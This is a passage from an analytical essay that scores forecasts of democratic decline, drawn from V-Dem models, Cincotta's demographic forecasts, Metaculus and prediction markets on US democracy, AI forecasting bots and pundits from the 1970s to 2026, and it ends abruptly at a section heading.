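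The United States was not on the 2019 list, and V-Dem classed it as a liberal democracy at the end of both years. The forecasts on V-Dem's website go up to 2022–23, so none covers the American decline in 2025.

### Forecasts from 2007

In 2007 the demographer Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council used a simple statistical model and United Nations population projections to make ten-year forecasts of liberal democracy. Cincotta scored the forecasts for 2010 to 2020 after that period ended, in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy* (2021), counting any country that Freedom House rated Free as a liberal democracy.

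The forecasts rest on the theory that countries with very young populations struggle to provide enough schools and jobs, and so have trouble keeping a liberal democracy. The odds improve when the median age reaches about 26 and the number of children each worker supports falls. Cincotta expected at least one new liberal democracy in each of two groups of countries reaching this stage, and he expected three young democracies in West Africa to lose their Free rating.

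| Forecast for 2010–2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| At least one of Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt becomes Free | Tunisia did, in 2014 |
| At least one of Ecuador, Colombia and Venezuela becomes Free | None did, and Venezuela dropped to Not Free |
| Benin, Ghana and Mali all stop being Free | Mali and Benin did, and Ghana stayed Free |

Regional experts had mostly dismissed the North African forecast and found the South American one plausible, so they were wrong on both. Many Africa specialists had also thought Mali's democracy was solid before junior officers overthrew it in 2012.

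Cincotta concludes that the forecasts did surprisingly well but predicted too much liberalisation. The bigger failure was outside the three groups, where ten countries past the youthful stage, which the theory treated as safer, lost their Free rating. They included Hungary, Mexico, Indonesia and India. Tunisia's success was brief, as its president dismissed the government seven months after the forecast period ended.

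Cincotta gave no probabilities for individual countries, so we can't compute a Brier score. Cincotta also evaluated the forecasts personally, ten years later, which left some room for leniency. But the evaluation reports the misses plainly, and the forecasts were specific enough for anyone to check against Freedom House's ratings. The forecasts were too optimistic, like V-Dem's. Forecasters working in 2007 had seen democracy spread for three decades and projected some of that trend forward.

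### Smaller changes and monthly forecasts

V-Dem's researchers have tried to forecast without the four categories. *2022-2023 Forecasts*, by Beger, Maxwell and Morgan, describes the Democratic Space Barometer, which covers six areas: civil society, public corruption, elections, checks on the government, individual freedoms and the media. It uses twelve random-forest models, two for each area, to estimate the probability of a substantial deterioration within two years and, separately, of a substantial improvement.

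The barometer forecasts large one-year changes in V-Dem indices, with a separate threshold for each area. Albania's slip from 0.80 to 0.79 would be too small to count. The barometer can also give a country high probabilities of both improvement and deterioration, which the researchers read as a sign that the situation is fluid. Its forecasts are still judged against an index based mostly on expert ratings, so the worry that coders have become more pessimistic applies here too. But because the model also forecasts improvements, it can be wrong in either direction, and its errors would show whether it tends to be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

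*Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, a 2025 conference paper by Vilde Djuve, uses a much longer record of more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years to produce monthly forecasts for every country, three years ahead. The models give separate probabilities for coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and government-led liberalisation. Separating them is useful because "breakdown" can mean the end of a dictatorship or of a democracy. Djuve starts from a short list of predictors that earlier research had linked to regime change, then checks whether larger sets of variables predict any better.

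Long records have a drawback, since the causes of a coup in 1850 may have little to do with how an elected president takes control of the courts today. Djuve's 2025 forecasts can't be fully scored until 2028.

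## How forecasting platforms and prediction markets have done

Djuve's forecasts won't have a full score until 2028, but many questions on forecasting platforms close within a year or two. The platforms also record how each forecast changed, so anyone can check what people expected before they knew the outcome.

A Metaculus question has a headline, a deadline and resolution criteria that include rules for borderline cases. Forecasters can revise their probabilities until the question closes, and Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent answers more weight. If five people answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 60%, the ordinary median is 10%, but if the last two answers are the newest and count double, it rises to 15%. The fifth person could have answered 99% without changing either figure, so a few extreme forecasters have little influence. When the event happens or the deadline passes, Metaculus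 checks the facts against the criteria and resolves the question as Yes or No. It annuls the question if the criteria prove unworkable.

On a prediction market, the price of a contract is the forecast. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance will buy contracts at 20 cents, which pushes the price up. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Manifold uses play money, and any user can create a market there, write its rules and decide how it resolves.

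### The U.S. Democracy Threat Index

Metaculus and Bright Line Watch run a set of 39 questions about threats to American democracy. The questions cover six areas, including elections, civil liberties and the rule of law, according to Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025). Each asks whether a specific event will happen in 2025–26 and whether it will happen in 2027–28, and the index is the average probability. One question is whether the authorities will transfer a current or former citizen to a prison abroad. Another, in Bright Line Watch's list, resolves as Yes if the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket both give more than a 20% chance that a major party will nominate someone who has already won the presidency twice.

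A simple average gives every event equal weight, however serious it is, and a question may resolve Yes when somebody has only attempted something. For example, if the Justice Department announces an investigation of a leading Democrat in 2027–28, experts see a 79% chance of charges but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030.

Bright Line Watch dates the index's launch to 11 December 2025, when it became a tournament with $10,000 in prizes. Most of the money rewards accuracy from then on, and $2,500 rewards forecasts made at the time of Bright Line Watch's surveys. But Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) had already described the index as recently launched in October, and a companion question, Metaculus' *How will Bright Line Watch experts rate US democracy* (2025), opened on 11 September.

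By August 2026, 11 of the 37 questions that counted for 2025–26 had resolved as Yes. Four had done so before the December launch. The other seven included the five that forecasters had rated most likely, and two that they had rated at only 13% and 7%. None of the questions still open had a probability above 45%. Here are ten of the eleven events, with the forecasts that they will happen again in 2027–28:

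| Event in 2025–26 | Crowd, for 2027–28 | Median of three AI forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten people affiliated with the president receive pardons or commutations | 95% | 73% |
| White House directs agencies to target three or more prominent critics | 85% | 82% |
| Government investigates five or more top universities | 85% | 85% |
| Government tries to revoke a citizenship for conduct after naturalisation | 81% | 84% |
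| Justice Department overrides normal procedures to pursue an opponent | 80% | 75% |
| Two or more judges or legislators are victims of murder or attempted murder | 79% | 50% |
| Justice Department overrides normal procedures to protect the president or allies | 75% | 76% |
| A federal court holds part of the executive branch in contempt | 75% | 79% |
| Congress passes new limits on voting or registration | 51% | 27% |
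| A firm wins a $100 million benefit after $1 million in spending linked to the president | 30% | 50% |

The eleventh was Nancy Lacore's run for Congress so soon after leaving the navy.

The crowd clearly could tell likely events from unlikely ones. There is no final score yet because most of the remaining questions can't resolve as No until 31 December 2026. Scoring only the settled questions would favour pessimists, as it did with the experts' forecasts for Trump's second term.

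Many forecasts for 2025–26 fell during 2026, mainly because less time remained for the events to happen. If an event has a 30% chance of happening in a year, its hazard is constant and it has not happened after six months, the chance for the rest of the year is 1 − 0.7^0.5, or about 16%. After adjusting for this effect, Bright Line Watch found that most forecasts had been fairly stable since January. The exception was an investigation or prosecution of a leading Democrat, which had become more likely.

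The index for 2027–28 can't fall for that reason, because the period hasn't begun. It peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then settled at 39%, according to an Astral Codex Ten post. The post suggests that the November special elections or a grand jury's refusal to indict Letitia James may explain the drop, but there is little evidence for either beyond the timing.

### Events the crowd overlooked

The 13% and 7% forecasts were for events that had already happened. Lacore filed to run on 20 January 2026. The private prison company GEO Group had given $1 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising committee linked to Trump, and then received a no-bid contract worth more than $100 million from the Department of Homeland Security. Forecasters still considered both events unlikely in the summer, until AI forecasters pointed out the evidence.

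These two misses have squared errors of 0.76 and 0.86, so even if every other forecast were perfect, the crowd's Brier score would be about 0.05 over the 33 questions still open at launch.

How much an unexpected event lowers an individual forecaster's score depends on when the question closes. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists questions by the day Metaculus recorded the outcome, which can be months after the event, and notes that a question can have a retroactive closing date. If Metaculus backdates the close to the event, later forecasts don't count toward the score. If it doesn't, anyone who stayed at 7% is penalized for the whole period.

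Two of the original 39 questions for 2025–26 failed in other ways. AI forecasters prompted Metaculus to review the question about large mergers by citing earlier deals, such as Capital One's purchase of Discover. Metaculus found that the question's criteria required information the government doesn't publish, and annulled it. Metaculus also mistakenly resolved as Yes a question on whether federal troops would deploy in three or more large metropolitan areas, then annulled it and relaunched it in July.

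The AI forecasters sometimes misjudged whether an event met a question's resolution criteria. On four other questions, at least one of them gave a high probability because of something that had already happened, but Bright Line Watch did not think the evidence was good enough to resolve the question. The table shows these four questions and the two that the AI forecasters got right.

| Question for 2025–26 | Crowd | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status in August 2026 |
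|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader joins a campaign | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| $100 million benefit after $1 million in spending | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Open |
| Investigation or prosecution of a leading Democrat | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Open |
| Administration alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Open |
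| Official tells federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Open |

If the four open questions all resolve as No, Mantic will have the best Brier score on these six questions, at 0.21, followed by the crowd and FutureSearch at 0.32 and Preseen at 0.38. A single outcome can change this ranking. If the Justice Department announces a qualifying investigation before the end of the year, FutureSearch will move to first place with 0.19 and the crowd to last with 0.34. The scores don't measure overall accuracy, because these are the questions on which the forecasters disagreed most.

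### The crowd, the experts and the AI forecasters

The correlation between the crowd's probabilities and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 across the 2025–26 questions that were open when the AI forecasters answered them, but 0.88 for 2027–28. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of forecasts rose and fell together exactly.) Bright Line Watch explains that disagreements about 2025–26 were often about whether a past event already met the criteria. Forecasters can't disagree about past events in 2027–28 because that period hasn't started.

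Part of the 0.88 correlation between the crowd and the AI forecasters comes from both expecting this year's events to happen again. For events that had not happened in 2025–26, the correlation was 0.65. Both figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so the two groups could be wrong together.

The crowd gives a 66% chance that Trump's net worth will reach four times its pre-presidency value in 2027–28, while the AI forecasts range from 14% to 31%. The crowd gives a 45% chance that an official will order law enforcement to ignore a court, and the AI forecasters give 11–17%. The AI forecasters' averages for 2027–28 also differ, at 42% for FutureSearch, 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen. For prosecutions of opponents, some of their written explanations use the decades since Watergate as the reference class, while others use only 2025–26, which leads to much higher probabilities.

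All three have good records on other subjects. Preseen came third among more than 1,200 entrants in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting tournament, and Mantic came ninth. In August, FutureSearch was sixth in the summer tournament, one place behind Mantic. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) rates the simpler bots that Metaculus runs itself less highly. One built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring tournament, but also 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions. In every comparison up to then, a team of professional forecasters had beaten a team of bots.

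Bright Line Watch also put six of the index questions to its experts. After the correction for pessimism, their forecasts were close to the crowd's on most of them. On the question about an order to ignore a court, they were closer to the AI forecasters. It is too early to say who was right, because five of the six questions concern 2027–28 or the final weeks of 2026.

Outcomes are known for an earlier comparison, from February 2025, in which Bright Line Watch gave its experts and Metaculus forecasters the same questions with the same criteria. On the three events scored earlier, the Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the Insurrection Act would be invoked, 8% to an adjournment of Congress and 40% to an investigation of a leading Democrat. None happened in time, so the Metaculus forecasters scored 0.07. The experts' medians scored 0.29 before Little's correction and 0.05 after it.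 On this small and unrepresentative sample, the corrected medians did about as well as the Metaculus forecasters.

Metaculus forecasters also seem to have been too optimistic. In January 2025, on the question *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy until 2030*, they gave an 82.4% chance that it would, and a 60% chance that it would remain one until 2050. According to a comment on a later forum post, V-Dem's ratings decide the question. If so, the answer became No for every date in the question when Nord and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the United States was no longer a liberal democracy, and the 82.4% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.68.

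Metaculus forecasters also overestimated how democratic Kyrgyzstan would be. In *What will the democracy index of Kyrgyzstan be in 2022?* (nagolinc, 2020), the crowd's estimate was 4.37 on a ten-point scale, and the actual score was 3.62.

These errors don't show that the crowd is too optimistic in general, because a forecast that a country will stay a liberal democracy until 2030 can only be proved wrong, not right, before then.

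### The end of "Democracy as we know it"

Much vaguer questions attracted attention in 2025. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected prices from 8 October. The most alarming was 48% on Manifold's *Will Trump 2.0 be the end of Democracy as we know it?*

The market's rules originally listed martial law "at any point" and running for a third term among the events that would count. Its creator changed or clarified the rules on eleven dates between November 2024 and February 2026. Under the revised rules, martial law counts only if it lasts for an extended time or suppresses basic rights, and running for a third term means being on the ballot when the first primary takes place. For most events, two major news organisations must also declare, as institutions rather than through a columnist, that democracy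 has ended. If Trump dies or resigns first, the market resolves as No.

Some rules make it easier for the market to resolve as Yes. It would do so if the country amended the Constitution by the proper procedure to allow Trump a third term and he won the nomination. It can also resolve as Yes after fair elections in both 2026 and 2028, as the creator confirmed to a trader in Manifold's comments. In February 2025 the creator added a second route to Yes, a large fall in two of four international ratings. For V-Dem, the United States would have to fall below 0.55, but the creator did not say on which index. The country scored 0.57 on the liberal democracy index for 2025.

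The price started near 23% in February 2025, as Manifold showed, rose above 40% by the middle of the year and briefly reached 50%. By March 2026 it was back to 23%. Events must have caused some of this movement, but the rules were changing too, and we can't tell from the price how much each contributed. It is also hard to say what 48% was the probability of, though it was certainly not the probability that voters would lose the power to remove their rulers.

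Other headlines were misleading in the same way. The forum post listed a 25% chance on Metaculus that "The US won't be a democracy by 2030", but the question was whether *The Economist* would stop classifying the country as a democracy, which would require a score of 6 or lower out of 10. Metaculus' *What will be the Economist Democracy Index for the United States* (2025) showed a crowd estimate of 7.37 for the 2026 score in the summer of 2025. A Manifold market on a "constitutional crisis" traded above 50%, but it was to resolve according to Wikipedia, and a commenter on *Will the US experience a constitutional crisis* complained that Wikipedia's list set a very low bar.

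A former top trader on Manifold called the October collection very misleading in the comments. The trader suggested asking instead whether Trump will be president on 1 March 2029 without a constitutional amendment, and expected a price below 5%. Markets on Trump staying in power were already close to that:

| Question | Platform | 8 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's second term ends "Democracy as we know it" | Manifold | 48% | 23% |
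| US is still a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term | Manifold | 61% | 40% |
| *The Economist* stops classifying the US as a democracy before 2030 | Metaculus | 25% | 17% |
| Trump seriously attempts a third term | Manifold | 15% | 18% |
| Trump wins the 2028 election | Polymarket | 3% | 2% |
| Trump stays in power beyond 2028 | Metaculus | 3% | 3% |
| Civil war before 2031 | Metaculus | 4% | 3% |
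| Civil war before 2030 | Manifold | 13% | 8% |

The March figures come from a follow-up post, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026). None of these questions had reached its deadline by December 2026, so they mostly show how prices moved. Even "civil war" has an unexpected definition on Metaculus, which requires 500 combat deaths within six months, and only after the president has invoked the Insurrection Act.

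### Prices on distant events

The follow-up post argues that markets can't forecast slow democratic decline, because their prices barely moved while experts' ratings of American democracy fell by 14 points. But the ratings fell between November 2024 and April 2025, before the period the post covers. Between September 2025 and early 2026 they rose from 54 to 57, so the experts were becoming a little less worried while most of these prices also moved toward less risk. The post also recorded the October price of the "Democracy as we know it" market as 26% instead of 48%, which hid a 25-point fall.

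Long waits for a payout distort market prices. Suppose a trader is sure that Trump won't win a third term and can pay 95 cents for a No contract that returns a dollar in four years. The trader would earn about 1.3% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, a certain dollar in four years is worth only 85 cents today. Nobody has a reason to pay more than that for No, so the price of Yes could stay near 15 cents even if every trader thought the event was impossible.

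The post cites a study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a prediction market platform. More than 100 days before a market closed, prices were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, with unlikely events priced too high and likely ones too low. Prices for unlikely events such as a third term therefore overstate the danger, while the post's argument depends on prices understating it.

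The distortion also varies between platforms. Metaculus forecasters don't tie up money. Manifold lent its users play money for a long time, which reduced the problem. Polymarket began paying 4% a year on long-term political positions in September 2025, so its 2–3% price for a third Trump victory is probably more informative than a similar one would have been before then.

Markets have done better on questions that close soon. In March 2026 they favoured the Democrats to win the House and gave them nearly even odds of winning both chambers. The Democrats won both in November.

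### Who chose the questions

In the comments on the index's announcement, a user named Larks objected to Metaculus calling Bright Line Watch nonpartisan. Larks said the index listed things that left-wing academics thought the Trump administration might do, and had no questions that might make that administration look good or its Democratic predecessor look bad. Metaculus had also filled in answers for 2021–24 to provide base rates, and Larks thought some were too kind to Joe Biden. For example, Metaculus answered No to whether the Justice Department had overridden normal procedures to protect the president's family, despite the plea deal the department had offered Hunter Biden.

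Metaculus promised to reconsider the label. It replied that Bright Line Watch had harshly criticised Biden too, that conservative outlets cite its work, and that the index was meant to test its experts against outcomes and the crowd. Biden's record on the index wasn't perfect either, since Larks mentioned another question that resolved as Yes for 2023–24. But Metaculus mostly defended Bright Line Watch's reputation and didn't really answer the complaint about the choice of questions. Readers of Astral Codex Ten had similar objections, and one asked why no question covered a party letting large numbers of noncitizens vote.

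This criticism matters most when people use the index to compare presidents, because questions written in 2025 were bound to describe that year better than 2021. It matters much less for judging the forecasters, who can give a low probability to any question they consider far-fetched. The questions generally refer to "the president" rather than Trump, so they will also apply to whoever takes office in January 2029.

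## False alarms and missed breakdowns among public commentators

Metaculus specifies the event and the deadline before anyone forecasts. Columnists, politicians and authors of popular books usually specify neither, so checking their predictions takes some interpretation.

### Turning words into numbers

Scoring a verbal prediction requires an event, a deadline and some level of confidence, though context can sometimes supply whichever is missing. For example, a 2018 warning about what Trump's presidency would do to American democracy can reasonably be given a deadline of January 2021, when his term ended. If context doesn't help, the prediction can't be scored.

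Some predictions name an event but set no deadline, unlike Timothy Snyder's 2017 warning, which had a deadline but no event. The political psychologist Shawn Rosenberg told a conference in 2019 that voters without guidance from party bosses and trusted news anchors tend to choose authoritarian populists. Shenkman, in *Should We Be Scared?*, took this to mean that modern democracy cannot really last. Waiting cannot refute this prediction, because if democracy were still standing in 2060, Rosenberg could say that its end was yet to come. A claim that something can never happen has the opposite problem, since one occurrence refutes it but waiting never confirms it.

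Commentators' confidence is harder to recover. Tetlock told Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games* that people asked to put a number on "a distinct possibility" give answers from about 20% to about 80%. A commentator who uses the phrase could therefore have a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.64 whether or not the event happens, so the outcome can't be used to judge the forecast.

"Likely" is easier to score. If it covers 55% to 90%, a likely event that happens scores between 0.01 and 0.20, and one that doesn't scores between 0.30 and 0.81. Those ranges don't overlap, so a reader can at least count the prediction as a hit or a miss. The same is true of any phrase whose plausible meanings all fall on one side of 50%. An unqualified "will" presumably means 90% or more, so it scores at least 0.81 when wrong.

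### Choosing which predictions to count

People remember the forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or uncannily right, so a list drawn from memory would be skewed toward them. To be fairer, the list below starts from four debates and takes prominent forecasts from each, whether or not they came true. The debates were about whether rich democracies would survive the 1970s, whether democracy would spread further in the 1980s, whether Trump's first presidency would break American democracy, and whether Hungarians could vote Viktor Orbán out.

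Each forecast must have been made before its outcome, and reassurances count as well as alarms. Deciding which forecasts are "prominent" still takes judgment, and the list is far too short for the share that proved correct to mean much.

### The 1970s and 1980s

The Trilateral Commission, a group of private citizens from Western Europe, North America and Japan, published *The Crisis of Democracy* (Crozier, Huntington and Watanuki, 1975), a study of whether democracies were becoming ungovernable. The study opened with other people's gloomy forecasts. It repeated a report that Willy Brandt, before stepping down as West German chancellor in 1974, thought Western Europe had "only 20 or 30 more years of democracy left in it". A senior British official expected an eventual dictatorship if Britain could not deal with inflation and a looming depression. Japan's new prime minister, Takeo Miki, warned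 that Japanese democracy would collapse without major reforms and a recovery of public trust.

Brandt's forecast is the easiest to score. Its latest deadline was 2004, and by then Western Europe had more democracies than in 1974, because Greece, Portugal and Spain had replaced their dictatorships. At Klimm's rate, a single country with the top Polity score has about an 8% chance of democratic breakdown over 30 years, and Brandt was forecasting the end of democracy across Western Europe.

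The British official's warning was conditional and had no deadline. British inflation fell, rose and fell again, so it is hard to say whether the condition was ever met. Miki's warning was also conditional, but Japan did not overhaul its electoral system until 1994, and its democracy had not collapsed by then. Miki's prediction was wrong unless the modest changes of the 1970s count as major reforms.

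Crozier and colleagues were more accurate than the people they quoted. They asked whether the industrial democracies could keep functioning through the last quarter of the twentieth century. Zbigniew Brzezinski, who directed the commission, wrote in an introductory note that they believed democracy was fundamentally viable. They were right, whether or not their reasons were. They also pointed out that pessimism may be justified now even if it was unfounded before, which applies to every later round of this argument.

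Huntington, one of the three, was gloomier nine years later in *Will More Countries Become Democratic?* (1984). He described how scholars' expectations had swung from optimism in the 1950s to pessimism a decade or so later and back to cautious optimism by about 1980, and he doubted that the new optimism was justified. He concluded that, with a few exceptions, democracy may well have spread as far as it would go, and he saw almost no chance for it in Eastern Europe while the Soviet Union dominated the region.

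Brazil, Uruguay, the Philippines, South Korea, Poland and Czechoslovakia all held competitive elections for a new government within six years. Huntington (2009), in *How Countries Democratize*, counted more than thirty countries that had moved from authoritarian to democratic government between 1974 and 1990. Diamond (1997) traced the trend to the overthrow of the Portuguese dictatorship in April 1974 and noted that it had reached Latin America by the late 1970s, so Huntington was doubting a trend that was already ten years old. He was right that Soviet power was the obstacle in Eastern Europe, but he did not expect it to disappear.

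### Trump's first term

In July 2016, four months before Trump's election, the political scientists Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk argued in the *Journal of Democracy* that citizens of rich democracies, especially younger ones, were becoming less attached to democracy and more open to alternatives such as military rule. They called this deconsolidation. Critics objected that they had counted only survey respondents who gave the importance of democracy the highest possible score, which exaggerated the gap between generations.

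Foa and Mounk didn't say when democracy would fail in any particular country, so their article can't be scored as a forecast of breakdown. They were right to doubt that long-established democracies were safe. But their emphasis on the young fits the American case badly, because voters under 30 preferred Hillary Clinton to Trump by a wide margin.

*How Democracies Die* (January 2018), by Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, has a more alarming title than its forecasts justify. They listed four warning signs of an authoritarian politician and found all four in Trump: weak commitment to democratic rules, denying that opponents are legitimate, tolerating violence, and readiness to restrict opponents' liberties. Of the three possible futures they sketched, they thought the most likely was continued polarisation, more broken conventions and more fighting over institutions. That has happened, although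 it was not a difficult forecast. They did not predict that American democracy would end by any date, or that a president would try to stay in office after losing. But one of their tests for weak commitment was refusing to accept election results, and they pointed out that Trump had already threatened to do so in 2016.

The broadcaster Joe Scarborough, a former Republican congressman, called Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, the professors who wrote *How Democracies Die*, alarmists on television. In March 2018 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that American democracy was much stronger than Trump's chaotic administration, according to AlterNet's *Experts who warned Trumpism could destroy US democracy in 2018* (2020). Levitsky replied two years later that the book had not been alarmist enough. Scarborough and the professors were mostly answering different questions. Scarborough was right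 if he meant that voters would still be able to remove Trump, which they did in November 2020. His claim looks weaker if it also covers Trump's second term, when V-Dem stopped classing the country as a liberal democracy.

The worst reassurances came in the days after the 2020 US presidential election. On 9 November, *The Washington Post* quoted an unnamed senior Republican who saw no harm in humouring Trump for a while because, in their view, he was not plotting to stop Joe Biden from taking power.

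Two days later, the Cornell political scientist Thomas Pepinsky, who studies authoritarian government in Southeast Asia, considered whether his profession had raised a false alarm. *Were Political Scientists Too Pessimistic About American Democracy?* (Pepinsky 2020) begins with his own record. He had predicted violence on Election Day and a Russian or Iranian attack on electronic voting systems, and neither had happened. He now thought an orderly transfer of power to Biden was the most likely outcome.

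On 6 January 2021 a mob broke into the Capitol to stop Congress certifying the election result. Lieberman and Mettler (2023), in *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context*, describe how it came within feet of the fleeing vice president. Pepinsky had therefore raised a false alarm and given a false reassurance within about two weeks. The word "orderly" in his reassurance was wrong, but he was right that the institutions would do their jobs, since Congress certified the result that night and Biden took office on schedule. In the same post he had also written that Trump would not leave willingly and asked what people would do if they believed elections were being stolen.

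Pepinsky concluded that nobody could know whether political scientists had been too pessimistic, because nobody had a good measure of how strong American institutions were. He thought his colleagues should revise either their view of those institutions or their view of the danger from Trump. One democracy's survival is weak evidence on either point, for the same reasons that apply to Miller's 11.1%.

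Pepinsky had a persuasive account of why the commentary might be skewed. Scholars of American politics know how hard the federal system is to change, while scholars of other countries recognise behaviour that has preceded breakdowns abroad. Little's later study is consistent with this, since specialists in American politics made the best forecasts on Bright Line Watch's panel. Pepinsky also noticed that colleagues who thought Trump was merely a bad president tended to keep quiet, because there was no demand for "this is bad, but normal". If so, the political scientists who appeared in newspapers in those years were much more worried than the profession as a whole.

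### Whether Orbán could lose

Six Hungarian opposition parties united against Orbán for the April 2022 election. Polls on the eve of the vote put his party, Fidesz, only about five points ahead, but it won by about 20. Bojar, Gáspár and Róna (2022) recalled in *Can they ever win?* that an opposition victory had looked plausible, and perhaps likely, until the last weeks of the campaign. David Baer correctly predicted the result a month before the vote in a Bulwark article titled *Expect a Viktor Orbán Win Next Month*, writing that Orbán had manipulated the electoral system to his party's advantage.

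The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who has worked on Hungarian constitutional law since the 1990s, then explained the system in *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022). She described districts with fewer voters in the Fidesz countryside than in opposition cities, near-total control of broadcasting, and threats to the jobs of people on public-works schemes. The opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on public television. Scheppele concluded that as long as Orbán had complete control over the election rules, he "can remain in power indefinitely".

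He still controlled them when he lost the April 2026 election. Tisza, the party of the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz fell to 52 seats, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaign group's account of the election.

The electoral rules that had kept Orbán in power also gave Magyar his supermajority. Scheppele (2026) explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that the system awarded a large bonus to whichever party won enough of the countryside. Orbán won 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote in 2022, and Magyar won 71% with 55%. Magyar had spent two years campaigning in villages that earlier opposition leaders had rarely visited.

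Scheppele's earlier article had cited a study showing that, on Orbán's original map, Fidesz would finish ten seats ahead if it and the left-wing opposition won the same number of votes. That is a serious handicap for any challenger, but an 18-point lead is enough to overcome it. The evidence available in 2022 therefore supported "very hard to beat" but not "indefinitely".

Commentators have since explained Orbán's defeat with some of the same facts once used to explain his victories. Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, argue that control of the media left the party's leaders unable to see how popular Tisza was or to change course. The share of Hungarians who felt threatened by war, Orbán's main theme, had dropped from 46% to 29% in a year. This explanation may well be right, but if media control accounts equally well for a landslide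 and a rout, it couldn't have helped anyone predict the result in early 2026. Polls would have been more useful, since they showed Magyar ahead, although anyone who remembered 2022 had good reason to distrust them.

The next forecasts about Hungary will be easier to check. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, cites research finding that, over the last thirty years, 90% of countries that recovered from autocratic capture slid into another autocratic episode within five years. Scheppele doesn't turn this into a probability for Hungary, and a new episode can stop well short of a breakdown. Still, a confident forecast of recovery needs a reason to expect Hungary to be among the other 10%.

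### The ledger

| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Willy Brandt, by 1974 | Western European democracy ends within 20 or 30 years | Too gloomy |
| British official, mid-1970s | Dictatorship eventually, if economic problems persist | Unscorable |
| Takeo Miki, 1974 | Japanese democracy collapses without major reforms | Too gloomy, probably |
| Crozier and colleagues, 1975 | Democracy remains viable in industrial countries | Right |
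| Huntington, 1984 | Few more countries will become democratic | Too gloomy |
| Foa and Mounk, 2016 | Established democracies are becoming less secure | Unscorable |
| Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2018 | Polarisation and broken conventions continue | Right |
| Joe Scarborough, 2018 | American democracy withstands Trump's presidency | Right for the first term |
| Shawn Rosenberg, 2019 | Modern democracy cannot last | Unscorable |
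| Pepinsky, before the 2020 election | Violence or a foreign cyberattack on Election Day | Too gloomy |
| Republican official, 9 November 2020 | Trump is not trying to stop Biden taking power | Too calm |
| Pepinsky, 11 November 2020 | Orderly transfer of power | Too calm |
| David Baer, March 2022 | Orbán wins in April | Right |
| Scheppele, July 2022 | Orbán cannot lose while he controls the rules | Too gloomy |

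Eleven of the fourteen entries can be scored. Four were right, five were too gloomy about democracy and two were too calm. The two calm errors concern the same ten weeks, so they amount to little more than one mistake. The entries also differ greatly in difficulty. Baer had to predict one election a month away, while Brandt was looking decades ahead.

### Breakdowns with little warning

Counting only predictions leaves out the democratic failures that hardly anyone predicted, and including those would make commentators look too calm. Hungary is a good example. The host of Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary, Viktor Orbán, and its Democratic Decline* (2022) said that people had considered the country a real success for liberal democracy after the Soviet collapse. Scheppele admits that Fidesz's victory in 2010 did not seem especially dangerous at the time, because the party had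 led a coalition government a few years earlier and had left office after losing an election.

Hungary and Venezuela had both passed what was then a standard test. In a 1991 book, Huntington proposed treating a democracy as consolidated once power had changed hands through elections twice. Hungarian voters removed the government in 1994, 1998 and 2002. Venezuela's two main parties had alternated in office for decades, including years when soldiers ruled much of South America, before Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. The test measures whether past governments accepted defeat, and a new leader may not behave like them. Chávez had led a failed coup in 1992, which gave Venezuelans some warning.

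Many Western observers thought Turkey was moving towards democracy. Huntington, in *Democracy's Third Wave*, noted that its leaders had applied in 1987 to join the European Community, partly to strengthen democratic tendencies at home. Membership talks opened in 2005, under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Turkey has not joined, and by 2018 it was no longer an electoral democracy.

Tunisia was the only country to emerge from the 2011 Arab uprisings as a democracy. In May 2021, Middle East Eye, a London news site, published a leaked document advising President Kais Saïed to take emergency powers under an article of the constitution. He used the same article when he suspended parliament that July. A weaker warning sign was that Tunisia had dropped out of V-Dem's liberal democracy category during 2020.

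In August 2024, Kim Min-seok, an opposition politician in South Korea, began saying that the government was preparing for martial law. The president's office dismissed the claim as made up. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December. Lawmakers got past soldiers into the National Assembly and voted to end it within three hours, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later.

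Kim's warning was specific, public and correct, but few people outside his party took it seriously. Their doubt may have been reasonable, because opposition politicians in many countries make such accusations and nobody has counted how many come true. Without that count, a listener can't tell how seriously to take the next one. The outcome in South Korea is also consistent with the base rates, which show that coups in rich democracies very rarely succeed but are much less informative about how often people will attempt them.

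These five countries show that a shortage of prominent warnings is weak evidence of safety. They can't be used to estimate how often observers overlook a danger, since their breakdowns are famous partly because they were surprising.

### What Tetlock found about pundits

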